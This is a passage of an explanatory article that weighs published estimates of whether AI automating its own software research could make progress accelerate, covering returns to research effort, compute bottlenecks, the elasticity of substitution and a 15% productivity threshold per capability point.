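Two of the reductions are open to question. The one for larger systems comes from the gap between the two growth rates for image recognition, which may have other causes. Without that reduction, the final estimate would be 2.1. The reduction for experiments looks small. Davidson and Houlden's equation gives researchers and computing power equal weight, so if both had grown equally fast, fixing computing power would halve r instead of cutting it by a quarter, and the final estimate would be 0.8. They chose a smaller reduction partly because the largest training runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so researchers have not been able to run more experiments of that size.

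For the last adjustment, Davidson and Houlden put the limit of software efficiency perhaps ten orders of magnitude away. They reduce r by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency, so that it reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it falls to 1 after a sixth of those doublings, and progress then begins to slow. They acknowledge that r could fall much sooner or stay high until software is close to the limit.

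They ran many simulations, assuming that r starts between 0.4 and 3.6 and that AI initially speeds up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32. In about 60% of the simulations, more than three years of AI progress happened in one year, and in about 20%, more than ten years of progress did.

These results depend heavily on the assumed initial speed-up. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so software alone would have to improve six times as fast as before to deliver three years of progress in one. Their assumptions give a 60% chance that the initial speed-up is at least sixfold, and a 17% chance that it reaches the factor of 20 needed for ten years of progress in one. The simulations give almost the same chances of three and ten years of progress, 57% and 18%. Over a year, therefore, the cases in which feedback speeds up progress and those in which it fades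 roughly cancel out.

Feedback matters more for extreme outcomes. In 12% of the simulations, ten years of progress happens in four months. That requires software to improve 60 times as fast as before, well beyond the largest initial speed-up allowed in the simulations.

A serious undercount of past effort would also reduce the burst. If the initial speed-up were eightfold, their median, and that pace held, software would double 32 times in a year. If r were 0.6 instead of 1.2, it would double about 13 times, even before any limit came into play. That is still about three times the recent pace, which they put at four doublings a year.

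### Can AI researchers replace experiments?

Ho and Whitfill make a much larger reduction for fixed computing power. They combine experimental compute and labour with the same weights as in their estimate for OpenAI:

effort = experimental compute^0.67 × labour^0.33

If AI labour doubles while experimental compute stays fixed, effort rises by only 26%. Lasting acceleration then requires r to be above 3 instead of 1, which is equivalent to dividing r by 3 and keeping the threshold at 1. This reduces Ho and Whitfill's central estimates from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and even the top of their range for reinforcement learning falls from 2.71 to 0.9.

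This formula assumes that labour can partly replace experiments. If it could replace them more easily, effort would eventually grow in line with AI labour and the threshold would return to 1. If replacing them were harder, a fixed supply of experiments would cap effort. Progress could then keep accelerating only if improvements got easier to find as software improved (a negative beta).

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. A value above 1 means one input can readily replace another, and a value below 1 means a shortage of either holds back production. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate it for AI research, using 27 yearly records from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They looked at how much more computing power per employee companies used when wages rose relative to the price of computing. The estimate was 2.58, which suggests labour can readily replace computing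 power.

They then considered that useful experiments may have to grow with the largest models, so instead of measuring raw computing power, they counted how many experiments close to that size a company could run. The estimate fell to −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

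The data can't settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of the amount used for training. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments in advance, and the second version depends on that number. The first result isn't secure either, because it falls from 2.58 to 0.89 when the price of computing is calculated differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

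Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that progress might accelerate a lot even if the elasticity is below 1. The table shows how much faster than today progress could become with unlimited AI labour, fixed computing power and equal weights on the two inputs.

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
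| 0.71 | 6-fold |
| 0.83 | 32-fold |
| 0.91 | 1,000-fold |

An elasticity of about 0.7, as estimated for US manufacturing, would cap the speed-up at around sixfold. Davidson thinks the elasticity for AI research is probably above 0.83. AI researchers could design better experiments and stop unpromising ones early, and more efficient software would let the same chips run more experiments of a given kind.

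A sceptic could answer that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that the number of such experiments would not rise. Davidson replies that the number the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet software progress did not slow. This is good evidence against a strict ceiling on progress, but weaker evidence against a partial bottleneck, since the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same decade and may have made up for the fall in experiments.

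Davidson gives a 10% to 40% chance that software improvements alone could have the same effect in less than a year as a 100,000-fold increase in training computation, despite any bottlenecks.

### The 15% threshold

Humans still do much of the research today, so a doubling of software efficiency does not automatically double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split the feedback loop into three parts. Better software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and extra effort improves the software again. Acceleration sustains itself if

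r × (gain in effort per capability point) × (capability points per unit of efficiency) > 1

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Across past models, the score rose by about 6.5 points each time training computation grew 2.7-fold, or one unit on a natural logarithmic scale. They assume that an equal gain in software efficiency has the same effect, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They use their rough estimate of 1 for r.

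The required gain in effort per point is therefore 1 / (1 × 6.5), or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the current value, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding assistant, Claude Code. At the time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That works out to ln(4) / 16, or about 9% per point. At this rate, doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by about 48%, which isn't enough to keep progress accelerating.

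### What could overturn the result

In a July 2026 note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. They think the most uncertain link is how capability affects the pace of software progress, and they say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

A different r would be enough to change the conclusion. If research effort triples each year, the threshold depends on efficiency growth as follows:

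| Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Gain needed per point (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 7-fold | 1.8 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold gain that Ho considers most likely for recent years, 9% would be above the threshold. Undercounted effort would raise the threshold. If efficiency tripled each year but effort grew at a rate of 1.5 a year instead of 1.10, r would be 0.73 and each point would have to raise effort by 21%.

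The 9% is probably too high as an average, because it relies on the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. A twofold gain would give only 4% per point. The reported gain is also in productivity on engineering tasks, while total research effort includes experiments. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold gain raises effort by only about 3% per point.

But the recent rate could be much higher than the average over 16 points. If the gain rose from twofold to fourfold over the last four points, the recent rate would be 17%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the effect is growing, and point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite a comparison of AI and human decisions about what to do next in a research project. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans half the time,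 and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

Crossing the threshold might still bring only a short burst of progress. Suppose training has two parts that each take half the computation, and AI can improve only one. Even if that part needed no computation at all, total efficiency would only double. An experiment on speeding up the training of a small language model showed a similar pattern. AI agents found cheap improvements at first but nearly stopped making progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run, while human researchers kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

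Growth in computing power could have the opposite effect, since the 15% threshold assumes that computing power stays fixed. If better AI keeps attracting money for more chips, progress could keep accelerating even if software feedback alone were too weak to sustain it. Cunningham and colleagues expect this wider loop to work more slowly, and it depends on companies being able to build data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the United States.
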